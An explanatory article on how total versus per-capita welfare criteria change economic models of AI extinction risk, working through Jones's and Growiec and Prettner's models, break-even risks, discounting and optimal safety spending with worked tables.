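# Total and per-capita welfare in economic models of AI extinction risk

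## What are total and per-capita welfare, and where do they enter a model of AI extinction?

Total welfare and per-capita welfare are two ways of adding up how well people live over time. Both start with the average person's utility in a given year, a number that represents how good that year is for them. Total welfare multiplies this number by the population each year and then adds up the years. Per-capita welfare adds up the yearly averages without multiplying by population. Economists also call total welfare Benthamite, after Jeremy Bentham, and per-capita welfare Millian, after John Stuart Mill. The choice between them is an old one in the theory of economic growth, and it has come up again in economic models of artificial intelligence because some of the futures those models compare involve human extinction.

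In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses a simple model in which a social planner, an imagined decision-maker, can adopt an advanced AI or refuse it. If the planner refuses, consumption per person keeps growing at 2 percent a year. If the planner adopts, growth rises to 10 percent or more, but with probability δ every human dies at the moment of adoption. Growiec and Prettner (2026) make a similar comparison in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Growth is 1.75 percent a year if humans stay in charge and 5 to 40 percent after an AI takeover, with extinction either at once or later.

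Nobody knows the true risks, and Jones calls the yearly risks in his first example "completely made up". Both papers are about how much risk would be worth taking. To decide that, the planner needs a welfare function, which is a rule for scoring and comparing whole futures.

### Building the welfare function

The smallest piece is the utility $u(c)$ that one person gets from consuming $c$ in a year. Utility rises with consumption, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. A parameter γ, the curvature, sets how fast the gains shrink (Growiec and Prettner write θ for it). Jones uses

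$$u(c) = \bar u + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}, \quad \text{or} \quad u(c) = \bar u + \log c \ \text{ when } \gamma = 1.$$

The constant $\bar u$ sets how good life is compared with no life at all. Suppose American consumption today equals 1 and gives a utility of 6. With log utility, tenfold consumption raises utility to about 8.3, and utility can keep rising without limit as consumption grows. With γ = 2, the formula becomes $7 - 1/c$, so tenfold consumption raises utility to only 6.9, and utility approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit. For any γ above 1, $\bar u$ is the upper limit on utility.

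In Jones's first model, the planner chooses how long to run an AI that adds 10 percent growth and a 1 percent extinction risk each year. The choice depends heavily on γ, the curvature of the utility function, even before population size is considered. With log utility (γ = 1), the planner runs the AI for 40 years, which makes everyone 55 times richer, and accepts a 1-in-3 chance of ending humanity. With γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a risk of 4 percent.

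The planner also discounts future utility, only because it comes later, at a yearly rate ρ called the rate of time preference. Growiec and Prettner try rates from 0.2 to 5 percent. Utility a century away keeps 82 percent of its weight at the lowest rate and less than 1 percent at the highest.

A model of AI extinction represents survival as the probability $S(t)$ that humanity still exists at time $t$. The hazard rate is the chance of extinction in a year, given survival so far. At a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, humanity has about a 67 percent chance of surviving Jones's 40-year run.

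The last piece is the number of people, $N(t)$, and here the two criteria part:

$$\text{Total:} \quad W = \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\, S(t)\, N(t)\, u(c(t))\, dt$$

$$\text{Per-capita:} \quad W = \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\, S(t)\, u(c(t))\, dt$$

A general version replaces $N(t)$ with $N(t)^\nu$. The exponent ν, the population weight, is 1 for total welfare, 0 for per-capita welfare, and in between for mixtures of the two. Growiec and Prettner write out all these forms. Their general formula also has a parameter for aversion to inequality, which they set aside in their numerical work. Oddly, they put humanity's total consumption inside the utility function, where Jones puts consumption per head. When population grows, the Millian formula is a sum of average utilities only if it uses consumption per head, because total consumption can rise while everyone stays as poor as before.

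The same two economists had used the mixed criterion a few months earlier. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, let time run in steps, with a constant chance $M$ of extinction at each step and a population that grows by a factor $1+n$. Expected welfare is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (1-M)^t\,(1+n)^{\nu t}\,u(c_t).$$

They include the exponent partly as a description of how people behave. People seem to give future generations less weight than the living, and one explanation is that their preferences lie closer to the Millian end. (In that paper the exponent goes by θ, the letter that stands for curvature in the 2026 one.)

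### A world of two periods

To see the difference between total and per-capita welfare, suppose 1 billion people live in period 1, each with utility 10, and 4 billion live in period 2, each with utility 12. The planner gives utility in period 2 half weight because it comes later. Survival is certain except in the last column.

| Criterion | Period 1 | Period 2 | Welfare | Welfare if humanity dies out after period 1 |
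|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total (ν = 1) | 1 × 10 = 10 | ½ × 4 × 12 = 24 | 34 | 10 |
| Mixed (ν = ½) | 1 × 10 = 10 | ½ × 2 × 12 = 12 | 22 | 10 |
| Per-capita (ν = 0) | 10 | ½ × 12 = 6 | 16 | 10 |

Welfare numbers can only be compared within a row because the units differ between rows, so the welfare column doesn't show that total welfare makes this world "better". The share of welfare that extinction destroys can be compared across rows. It is 71 percent for the total planner, 55 percent for the mixed planner and 38 percent for the per-capita planner. These shares differ only because the population grows fourfold. If 1 billion people lived in each period, welfare would be 16 in every row.

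A chance of extinction works the same way. If humanity has a 90 percent chance of reaching period 2, the period 2 entries shrink by a tenth, and welfare falls to 31.6, 20.8 and 15.4.

### Why an empty world scores zero

All of these formulas give the years after extinction a score of zero. For total welfare this seems to follow automatically, since zero people times any utility is zero. For per-capita welfare it has to be assumed, because an average over nobody is undefined and $N^\nu$ doesn't settle the value when both $N$ and ν are zero. The zero has to come from the survival probability instead. *The Paradox of Doom* stops the sum at the extinction date for any value of ν.

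So the per-capita planner does count extinction as a loss, even though the headcount appears nowhere in the formula. In the two-period world welfare drops from 16 to 10. This planner gives no weight to how many people live through period 2, but somebody has to be there for the period to score at all. The contrast with a smaller disaster is stark. If half the people in period 2 were missing and the rest lived just as well, total welfare would fall from 34 to 22 while per-capita welfare would stay at 16. (Whether anyone should accept a criterion with that property is a question about the ethics of each view.)

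Assigning extinction a utility of zero only makes sense if being alive has positive utility. Without the constant $\bar u$, utility at γ = 2 would be $-1/c$, which is negative however rich people become, so a planner would prefer extinction to any life. Jones adds $\bar u$ to prevent this. Growiec and Prettner instead use a utility function that equals zero at a consumption level of 1, which they interpret as bare subsistence, and assume that consumption never drops below that level.

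Growth theory could mostly ignore the constant in the utility function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper on saving began this line of work, took future population as given. Every plan he compared had the same people living in the same years, so adding a constant to everyone's utility could not change which plan was best. He assumed that utility has an upper limit, which he called Bliss, and used this freedom to subtract the limit from each year's utility so that an infinite sum could converge. Every year then scores below zero, which does not affect the choice of how much to save. But if the same formula were applied to extinction, with empty years scored at zero, it would rank an early end above survival.

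### The value of a year of life

How far above zero does ordinary life lie? Jones answers with the value of a year of life,

$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}.$$

The value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption, is $u(c)/(u'(c)c)$. The numerator is the utility of living the year. Dividing by $u'(c)$, the utility of one more unit of consumption, converts that utility into units of consumption, and dividing by $c$ converts those into years of average consumption. Jones takes the value of a statistical life to be around 10 million dollars for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left, which makes each year worth about 250,000 dollars. Consumption per person is around 40,000 dollars a year, so a year of life is worth roughly 6 years of consumption.

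That figure determines the constant $\bar u$. For $v$ to equal 6 at today's consumption, $\bar u$ must be 6 with log utility and 7 with γ = 2, the values used in the earlier example. For γ of 1 or more, $v(c)$ also rises as people get richer, because extra consumption becomes worth less to them while a year of life keeps its full value. A richer population therefore has more to lose from a gamble on extinction.

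Since $v(c)$ describes a single person, planners who disagree about ν can agree about it. Their judgments differ when the number of people changes. Under total welfare, 1 percent more people adds as much as a $v$ percent rise in everyone's consumption. Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Jones, point out that economists almost always measure growth per head, although population size may also matter for social welfare. *Population and Welfare*, an earlier version of their paper, finds that this value-of-life factor has averaged nearly 3 across countries since 1960. Welfare measured this way grew by more than 6 percent a year, against 2 percent for consumption. With ν = 0, population growth would add nothing. The choice of criterion therefore greatly affects measured welfare growth even when there is no risk of extinction.

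### The break-even risk

The models boil the planner's choice down to one number. The break-even risk, δ*, is the one-time probability of extinction at which adopting the AI and refusing it have equal expected welfare. Suppose refusal is worth 95 units of welfare, and adoption is worth 100 if humanity survives it. Since extinction scores zero, adoption with a 5 percent chance of extinction is also worth 95, so δ* is 5 percent. In general,

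$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{W_{\text{refuse}}}{W_{\text{adopt, if humanity survives}}}.$$

A planner who believes the actual risk is below δ* adopts AI, and one who believes it is above δ* refuses. A higher δ* therefore means that the planner tolerates more extinction risk, not that extinction is more likely. The choice of ν can affect δ* only through the two welfare values in the ratio, so it changes δ* only if headcounts raise one value by a larger proportion than the other.

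### Where the labels and formulas come from

The names Bentham and Mill came into this area through work on optimal population size. Nerlove, Razin and Sadka (1982), in *Population size and the social welfare functions of Bentham and Mill*, studied parents who care about their own consumption, how many children they have and how well those children live. For the link to Mill, a note to the paper cites the economist Francis Edgeworth's review of Henry Sidgwick's *The Elements of Politics*, so Mill's name seems to have reached the formula second-hand. Nerlove, Razin and Sadka (1985), in *Population Size*, used the terms "Benthamite" and "Millian" and proved that the Benthamite optimal population is always larger than the Millian one. The proof does not settle how Jones's planner should treat extinction, because that planner takes the birth rate as fixed, while people in their setting choose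 how many children to have.

Growiec and Prettner present the Benthamite form as what economists usually assume for a social planner "within the framework of" the growth theory of Ramsey, David Cass (1965) and Tjalling Koopmans (1965), but the original works fit this description poorly.

Ramsey reasoned as a classical utilitarian and wanted to count everyone's well-being equally, which puts him closer to the Benthamite criterion of total welfare. But his model assumed a constant population, for which total and per-capita welfare differ only by a fixed multiple, so it doesn't show which he would have chosen for a growing population.

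In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* (1965), Koopmans modeled a growing population and used the per-capita criterion. He described his welfare function as a sum of future per-capita utilities, and found that a best path exists at a discount rate of zero but not at any lower rate. A planner could therefore treat all generations alike. Weighting every individual alike instead means multiplying each year's average utility by a growing population. This amounts to discounting average utility at a negative rate, so no best path exists. Koopmans called the per-capita result a "close escape for virtue". He wrote that anyone who prefers to weight by population has to discount the future at a positive rate, and so treat people differently according to when they live.

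The evidence on Cass is second-hand. According to *Population Growth*, a teaching page on the history of economic thought from HET Website, Cass also discounted average utility at ρ alone while the population in his model grew. The page credits Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz with a persuasive defence of the population-weighted version in a 1970 book, and uses that version in its own account of the model. Growiec and Prettner's attribution therefore fits a later convention better than it fits Cass or Koopmans.

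In HET Website's comparison, the two versions differ only in the discount rate. Cass discounts average utility at ρ, while Arrow and Kurz discount it at ρ − n, where n is the population growth rate. Jones's welfare function has the Arrow–Kurz form. It gives a finite answer only if ρ is larger than n, which is Koopmans's condition in modern notation.

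## How does population growth change the measured cost of extinction?

Discounting at ρ − n instead of ρ follows directly from the total welfare formula once population grows at a constant rate. If $N_0$ people live today and their number grows at rate $n$, then $N(t) = N_0 e^{nt}$ people live $t$ years from now. Put this into the formula for total welfare and combine the two exponentials:

$$W = \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\, S(t)\, N_0 e^{nt}\, u(c(t))\, dt = N_0 \int_0^\infty e^{-(\rho - n)t}\, S(t)\, u(c(t))\, dt$$

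The integral on the right is the per-capita formula with ρ − n in place of ρ. If the planner weights each year by $N(t)^\nu$, the same step gives an effective discount rate of ρ − νn. So a total planner with ρ = 3 percent and 1 percent population growth ranks futures exactly as a per-capita planner with ρ = 2 percent would. Growiec and Prettner therefore use one set of calculations for every value of ν. They add that this works only if the decision to adopt AI does not change population growth.

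Now suppose that everyone who will ever live has the same utility $u$ each year, and that nothing else threatens humanity. Extinction today destroys the whole integral. Per person alive today, the loss is

$$\frac{u}{\rho} \ \text{ under per-capita welfare,} \qquad \frac{u}{\rho - n} \ \text{ under total welfare.}$$

Dividing by today's population makes the two losses comparable, because both planners then give the present year a score of $u$. Each loss can be counted in present years, meaning years of life for today's population at today's standard of living.

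| ρ | n | Per-capita loss (present years) | Total loss (present years) | Ratio ρ/(ρ − n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 33 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 1.5% | 1% | 67 | 200 | 3 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 3% | −1% | 33 | 25 | 0.75 |
| 1% | −1% | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |

Population growth of 1 percent adds half to the loss when ρ is 3 percent and triples it when ρ is 1.5 percent. When population shrinks, the total planner loses less from extinction than the per-capita planner, because later years contain fewer people.

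Assuming constant utility understates the gap if people will get richer. With log utility of 6 today and consumption growth $g$, utility in year $t$ is $6 + gt$, and its discounted sum at an effective rate $r$ is $6/r + g/r^2$. In the first row of the table, 2 percent consumption growth raises the ratio from 1.5 to about 1.58, and 10 percent growth raises it to about 1.77. The ratio rises because growth puts more of the value into distant years, to which the total planner gives extra weight.

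### When population growth catches up with the discount rate

As n approaches ρ, the total planner's loss grows without limit. At n = ρ, the extra people in each later year exactly offset the discounting, so every year counts as much as the present one and the sum is infinite. Any reduction in extinction risk, however small, would then justify any finite sacrifice. The planner also can't rank two futures if both have infinite value. For n above ρ, the expression $u/(\rho - n)$ no longer gives the value of the integral, so its negative sign doesn't mean that extinction would be a gain.

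Trouble starts before that point. At ρ = 1 percent, raising n from 0.9 to 0.99 percent raises the ratio from 10 to 100, and nobody can forecast long-run population growth to a tenth of a percentage point. The ratio of 10 already depends on people in the very distant future. At an effective discount rate of 0.1 percent, half of the total planner's loss lies more than 693 years away, when the population would be 512 times as large as today's. (Whether a model should assume such a path is a separate question.)

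### Extinction risk as a reason to discount

A yearly chance of extinction pushes in the opposite direction from population growth. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner leave out ordinary time preference to study this effect alone. Each step in their sum carries a weight equal to

$$(1 - M)(1 + n)^{\nu}$$

times the weight of the step before, where $M$ is the chance of extinction per step. The sum is finite only if this factor is below 1. For a total planner with 1 percent yearly population growth, that requires an extinction hazard above 0.99 percent a year, which would leave humanity about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century. At ν = ½ the hazard has to exceed about 0.5 percent, and for a per-capita planner any positive hazard is enough. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge in a footnote that the condition can fail when $M$ is very low. They expect other motives for discounting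 to fill the gap.

A purely selfish person has the same reason for impatience whether the danger is their own death or everyone's. But for someone who cares about a whole family line, births can replace individual deaths. If the family's size stays constant, individual mortality drops out of the discount factor and only $1 - M$ remains, because births cannot offset extinction.

When time preference is included again, the effective discount rate in continuous time is ρ + M − νn. A background hazard M therefore brings the two planners' losses closer together. At ρ = 1.5 percent and n = 1 percent, the total planner's loss was three times the per-capita planner's. Adding a hazard of 1 percent a year from other causes lowers that ratio to 2.5/1.5, or about 1.7.

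Growiec and Prettner conclude from the role of $M$ that if people come to believe extinction is more likely, they discount the future more heavily and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. They suggest this may help explain why societies spend so little on climate change, pandemics and AI risk.

The first half of this argument is sound in their model, but whether the second half is sound depends on what prevention does. The table shows what four kinds of prevention would be worth, again in present years. It assumes ρ = 1 percent, constant utility and a constant population, so ν makes no difference.

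| Yearly hazard | Cut it by 0.1 points | Halve it | Remove it | Remove it 50 years from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 7.6 | 7.6 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| 2% | 1.1 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 11.9 | 83.3 | 4.1 |

The column for a cut of 0.1 points fits the paradox. Cutting a large hazard by 0.1 points is worth less than cutting a small one by the same amount, because the world with the large hazard remains dangerous even after the cut. But removing the hazard entirely is always worth more when the hazard is larger, and halving it is worth most at intermediate levels. Delay brings the paradox back at high hazards, because humanity may well go extinct before a slow project pays off.

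Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for cases where people might believe a particular intervention would lower the risk. This exception is very large, because prevention means lowering the risk. Their mechanism applies better to long-term investments that don't change the hazard, such as infrastructure that takes decades to pay off. It also matters little for a one-time risk at the moment of adopting AI. If people raise their estimate of that risk from 1 to 10 percent, they still value the future after survival just as much, so removing the risk becomes ten times as valuable.

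Population growth matters more for a lasting cut in the yearly hazard than for a single escape from extinction. With constant utility, a small permanent cut is worth $u/(\rho + M - \nu n)^2$ per unit of hazard removed, where the effective discount rate is squared. If the existing hazard is close to zero, the ratios of 1.5, 3 and 10 between total and per-capita welfare therefore become 2.25, 9 and 100. The ratios grow because the cut protects humanity in every later year, and the total planner gives more weight both to reaching those years and to everything after them.

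### What a planner would give up for safety

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner convert these losses into a willingness to pay. They compare a future in which safe AI makes consumption grow quickly with one in which the same AI might kill everyone, and calculate what share of consumption the planner would give up, every year forever, to have the safe version. With log utility, 30 percent growth and a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption at a discount rate of 3 percent, and 98.3 percent at a discount rate of 1 percent.

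These figures sound absurd, but they follow from the logarithm. Under log utility, halving consumption always costs 0.69 units of utility, for a billionaire as much as for a pauper. Let $E$ be the fraction of consumption that the planner keeps. Giving up the rest costs $\ln(1/E)$ every year. A 10 percent risk of immediate extinction costs a tenth of all future utility. If $C_0$ is today's consumption, $g$ the growth rate and $r$ the effective discount rate, the discounted average of yearly utility is $\ln C_0 + g/r$, so the planner is indifferent when

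$$\ln(1/E) = 0.1 \times \left(\ln C_0 + \frac{g}{r}\right).$$

The published figures fit this formula if $\ln C_0$ is about 10.76. At a 3 percent rate, average utility is then 20.76. A tenth of that is 2.08, which is the utility lost by halving consumption three times, so the planner keeps one-eighth of consumption. At 1 percent, average utility is 40.76, and the planner halves consumption almost six times. The sacrifice is less grim after the first few years, because at 30 percent growth, people who keep one-eighth of their consumption return to today's level in about seven years and then get steadily richer.

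A value of 10.76 for utility today looks odd because it implies that consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level. The 47,000 would make more sense as yearly consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. Using Jones's value of 6 instead changes the result little. The planner would still give up 80 percent at the 3 percent rate and 97 percent at the 1 percent rate.

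The discount rate appears only in the formula's growth term, so without consumption growth the planner would give up about 66 percent of consumption at any discount rate. A planner who cares more about distant years loses more from extinction but also gives more weight to later payments, and in this case the two effects cancel. Yearly willingness to pay can therefore reflect little of the effect of population growth. With a discount rate (ρ) of 3 percent and population growth of 1 percent, moving from per-capita to total welfare raises the payment from 87.5 to 92.4 percent of consumption, but raises the value of the lost future by a much larger proportion.

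Growiec and Prettner don't separate people alive today from people born later, but we can make a rough split using Jones's typical 40-year-old, who has about 40 years left. In the safe future with 30 percent growth, the years after that account for a little under half of total discounted value at a 3 percent discount rate, and about 87 percent at 1 percent. The higher willingness-to-pay figure therefore depends heavily on people who don't exist yet.

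Log utility is the cautious choice. According to Growiec and Prettner, with higher curvature the planner would either refuse the AI or give up almost all consumption to make it safe. They conclude that current spending on AI safety is far too low, since even two 1 percent risks, one immediate and one 50 years later, would justify giving up at least 10 percent of consumption a year. But willingness to pay is only an upper limit on sensible spending, which would be zero if money did nothing to reduce the risk.

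### How much rests on people alive today

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, adds the effectiveness of spending to the analysis. He starts with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. In the baseline case, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one full year of GDP would remove half of the removable part. As in his earlier paper, he values a life at about 10 million dollars, which here equals roughly 180 years of average consumption.

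Counting only people alive today, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The spending is this high mostly because of the value placed on life. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to someone whose life is valued at 10 million dollars, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

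Jones then adds one future generation, equal in number to the present one. He counts a newborn's life as worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, and so describes the value at stake as tripling. Optimal spending rises to 29.5 percent of GDP, which is less than double the amount justified by counting only people alive today, because additional spending has diminishing returns. The baseline policy removes two-thirds of the removable risk, and the larger budget removes 87 percent.

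The inputs are guesses, so Jones also runs 10 million simulations over a range of values:

| | Only people alive today | With one future generation |
|---|---|---|
| Average optimal spending | 8.1% of GDP | 18.4% of GDP |
| Simulations where at least 1% of GDP is optimal | 65.1% | 84.2% |
| Simulations where zero is optimal | 33.1% | 15.0% |

Counting future people makes the clearest difference when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. In many of those simulations, spending nothing is best if only people alive today count, but some spending is worthwhile once one future generation is included. Jones's abstract gives a cautious summary of the main result, that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile in most scenarios even with no weight on future generations. In a Stanford GSB article (2026), Jones declines to name an exact figure but says the right one is far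 above current spending.

Jones adds future people as a lump sum, so neither n nor ν appears in his model, but the first table can be used to connect them to it. At his discount rate of 1 percent, 40 more years of life are worth 33 present years. The per-capita planner values the whole future at 100 present years, three times as much. A total planner who expects 0.9 percent population growth values it at 1,000, thirty times as much. Jones doesn't run that case, but with stakes thirty times as high, his formula gives optimal spending of about half of GDP. The total planner's loss from extinction is ten times the per-capita planner's, yet the recommended budget is less than twice as large because hardly any removable risk is left for more spending to reduce.

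Shulman and Thornley (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, using ordinary government cost-benefit analysis. They expect a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million and discount at 7 percent a year for ten years, which gives a benefit of $646 billion.

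About 80 percent of the life-years saved, worth 517 billion dollars, would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if only their benefits are counted. Most of the other 20 percent would go to children born during the decade. The calculation leaves out later generations, so long-run population growth doesn't affect it. Its main weakness is the assumption that the package would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the true reduction were below about 0.08 points, the benefit to living Americans would no longer cover the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points a better estimate. If they also raise the value of a life to 11.8 million dollars and lower the discount rate to 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. But they offer no detailed estimate of what each measure would achieve.

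Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason for leaving distant generations out. If the absence of future people would be an overwhelming loss, a tiny reduction in risk justifies almost any sacrifice by the living, and no democratic government could keep up such a policy. A total planner with n close to ρ would call for the same sacrifices. They think governments would lose little by stopping at cost-benefit analysis, since the best measures pass it anyway and each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of spreading widely, and a 10 percent chance of destroying civilization if it does. Halving either chance lowers the overall risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but then halving the other removes only another 0.25 points. How far this holds for real measures is a matter of judgment.

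Refuges are the main exception. A shelter in which a small group could survive and later rebuild would save few people alive today, so it does badly in an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley would fund it with what citizens are willing to give for the sake of future generations. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion, which they think is enough for extensive refuges. For a total planner, most of a refuge's value lies in the large population that might descend from the survivors. A per-capita planner wouldn't need the population to grow back, because a few thousand survivors who lived well would get the same yearly score as billions who lived equally well.

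## When does the choice between the two criteria make no difference?

If the population is growing, a total planner loses more from extinction than a per-capita planner does, but may also gain more from faster economic growth. If the loss and the gain are both larger by the same proportion, the two planners make the same decision. This happens in the first model of Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, where a planner chooses how long to run a dangerous AI. The figures below come from the 2023 working paper, which Jones published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

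### How long to run a dangerous AI

The planner chooses how many years, $T$, to run the AI. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate $g$, and humanity faces a yearly extinction hazard $\delta$ (elsewhere, $\delta$ is a one-time risk). Running the AI for $T$ years therefore multiplies consumption per person by $e^{gT}$ and gives humanity a survival probability of $e^{-\delta T}$.

Jones then removes time from the problem. All the risk and all the growth arrive at the moment of choice, so humanity either dies at once or consumes $c = c_0 e^{gT}$ every year from then on. With a population weight ν and population growth $n$, expected welfare is

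$$W(T) = \frac{N_0^{\nu}}{\rho - \nu n} \times e^{-\delta T}\, u(c_0 e^{gT}).$$

Jones writes this for a constant population and total welfare, where the fraction is $N/\rho$. How people are counted affects only the fraction, which doesn't contain $T$. As long as the fraction is positive and finite, it can't affect which $T$ is best.

To find the best $T$, set the derivative of the remaining part to zero:

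$$-\delta\, e^{-\delta T} u(c) + e^{-\delta T} u'(c)\, g\, c = 0 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad v(c^*) = \frac{u(c^*)}{u'(c^*)\,c^*} = \frac{g}{\delta}.$$

One more year of AI adds a proportion $g$ to everyone's consumption and carries a chance $\delta$ of losing lives worth $v(c)$ per year. When $\gamma$ is 1 or more, $v(c)$ rises as people get richer, so the planner runs the AI until $v(c)$ reaches $g/\delta$ and then stops. If $v(c)$ is already above $g/\delta$, the planner never starts.

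Markus' Academy (2023), a summary of a lecture Jones gave at Princeton, explains the result by saying that the planner uses AI until the value of the lost lives exceeds the gain from growth. Population size doesn't matter in this comparison because in a larger population, more people would lose their lives but more would also enjoy the growth.

The example in the table uses log utility, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard. The population is 8 billion today and grows at 1 percent, and ρ is 3 percent. The per-capita planner multiplies expected yearly utility by 1/0.03, or about 33. The total planner multiplies it by 8/0.02, or 400, counting people in billions.

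| Years of AI | Chance of survival | Yearly utility after survival | Expected yearly utility | Per-capita welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6 | 6.00 | 200 | 2,400 |
| 20 | 82% | 8 | 6.55 | 218 | 2,620 |
| 40 | 67% | 10 | 6.70 | 223 | 2,681 |
| 60 | 55% | 12 | 6.59 | 220 | 2,634 |

Both planners choose 40 years. They also agree that the gamble, which carries a one-in-three chance of ending humanity, raises expected welfare by only 12 percent.

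### What drives the answer instead

Jones reports the best run for three values of γ and two hazards, always with 10 percent growth and a year of life worth 6 years of consumption today:

| γ | Best run at a 1% hazard | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk | Best run at a 2% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% | 0 |
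| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% | 0 |

At a 1 percent hazard, $g/\delta$ is 10, so the planner stops when $v(c)$, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, reaches 10. With log utility, $v(c)$ is $6 + \log c$, so consumption must rise 55-fold to reach that point. With γ = 2, $v(c)$ is $7c - 1$, so consumption must rise only 57 percent. At a 2 percent hazard, $g/\delta$ is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so no planner in the table turns the AI on. The cut-off is a hazard of 10/6 percent, or about 1.67 percent, for all three values of γ, because Jones sets the value of life today to 6 in each case.

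Lower hazards give odd results under log utility. At a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, the planner following the rule runs the AI for 140 years and accepts a total extinction risk of 50 percent, more than at the higher hazard. Consumption rises to 1.2 million times today's level, which is hard to take seriously as a forecast. With γ = 2 and the same hazard, the planner runs the AI for 11 years and accepts a total risk of about 5 percent.

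People can still disagree about the gamble even though ν plays no part in it. Jones points out that the poor should be more willing to take it than the rich, because extra consumption is worth more to them relative to a year of life. With γ = 2, someone living on half of average American consumption has a $v(c)$ of 2.5. At a 2 percent hazard, the average American would not want to run AI at all, but this person would want to run it for about five years.

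### Why the size of today's population cancels

Let $x(t)$ be the average person's expected utility in year $t$ under some plan, counting years after extinction as zero. If the plan doesn't affect the number of survivors, its welfare is

$$W = N_0^{\nu} \int_0^\infty e^{-(\rho - \nu n)t}\, x(t)\, dt.$$

Every plan starts from the same population, so $N_0^{\nu}$ multiplies the welfare of each plan equally. It therefore doesn't affect the choice between plans, including whether to adopt AI, whatever the timing of gains and losses.

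In Jones's version, all $N$ people gain from growth and all $N$ die if the gamble fails. If only one person in ten got richer while everyone bore the risk, the highest hazard at which the AI is worth starting would fall from 1.67 to 0.17 percent with log utility. The two planners would still agree, because average utility is total utility divided by the same headcount.

If the gains went to a fixed number of people, say 800 million, the size of the world population would affect the decision, because a larger population would put more people at risk for the same gain. But it would affect both planners' decisions in the same way, so whether population size matters is a separate question from whether ν matters.

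### Why population growth cancels only sometimes

Population growth enters the integral and changes the weight of later years relative to earlier ones. It always cancels if the plans differ only in scale, so that $x(t) = a f(t)$, where the plans share the profile $f(t)$ but have different values of $a$. The integral of the weighted profile is then the same for every plan, so the plan with the highest $a$ ranks highest. In Jones's simple model, the profile is flat and $a$ is $e^{-\delta T}u(c_0 e^{gT})$.

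Tom Houlden (2024), in a post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, says that discounting has no effect in Jones's model because all the benefits arrive immediately. Immediate benefits are enough to produce this result, but Jones's rule also holds if growth and risk arrive year by year, as long as consumption stays flat once the planner turns the AI off.

A planner deciding whether to run the AI for one more year weighs a possible gain, slightly higher consumption in every later year, against the possible loss of all those years, each with the same utility. Both are constant streams that start now, so the effective discount rate multiplies them by the same number. The planner still stops when $v(c)$ equals $g/\delta$.

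This version requires that the planner can stop at any time. Suppose the only options are a 150-year run and no AI at all, with log utility, a 1 percent hazard and ρ = 2 percent. The per-capita planner accepts the run, but a total planner who expects 1 percent population growth refuses it. Only the first 40 years of the run are worth their risk, and the total planner gives more weight to the remaining 110 than the per-capita planner does.

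The assumption of flat consumption is harder to defend. As Houlden notes, it makes the planner choose between AI and no growth whatsoever. He adds 2 percent yearly growth without AI and lets the risk arrive over time. In the case that changes most, the best run falls from 37 years to 15. (These figures fit a γ of 1.01, 10 percent growth with AI, a 1 percent hazard and a 5 percent discount rate.)

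Houlden keeps the population constant, so his results are the same under both criteria. But ordinary growth brings the discount rate back into the rule, and with it ν. If growth without AI is $g_0$ and the effective discount rate is $r = \rho - \nu n$, the log-utility planner in his set-up stops when

$$v(c^*) = \frac{g - g_0}{\delta} - \frac{g_0}{r}.$$

Suppose $g$ is 10 percent, $g_0$ is 2 percent, the hazard is 1 percent and ρ is 2 percent. The right-hand side is then 7 for a per-capita planner, who runs the AI for 10 years. For a total planner with 1 percent population growth, it is 6. This equals the value of life today, so the total planner never runs the AI.

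The two planners choose differently because another year of AI raises utility by the same amount in every later year, while extinction would prevent a future in which people keep getting richer. The loss is therefore more concentrated in distant years than the gain.

### Four ways to break the agreement

The two-period world from earlier, with 1 billion people and then 4 billion, illustrates separately each way the two criteria can come to disagree. The per-capita planner weights period 2 half as much as period 1, while the total planner weights it twice as much as period 1. Without AI, utility is 10 in both periods. The extinction risk comes at the start, except in the fourth row.

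| With AI, if humanity survives | Break-even risk, per-capita | Break-even risk, total |
|---|---|---|
| Utility is 12 in both periods | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| The gain fades: utility is 14, then 10 | 21.1% | 11.8% |
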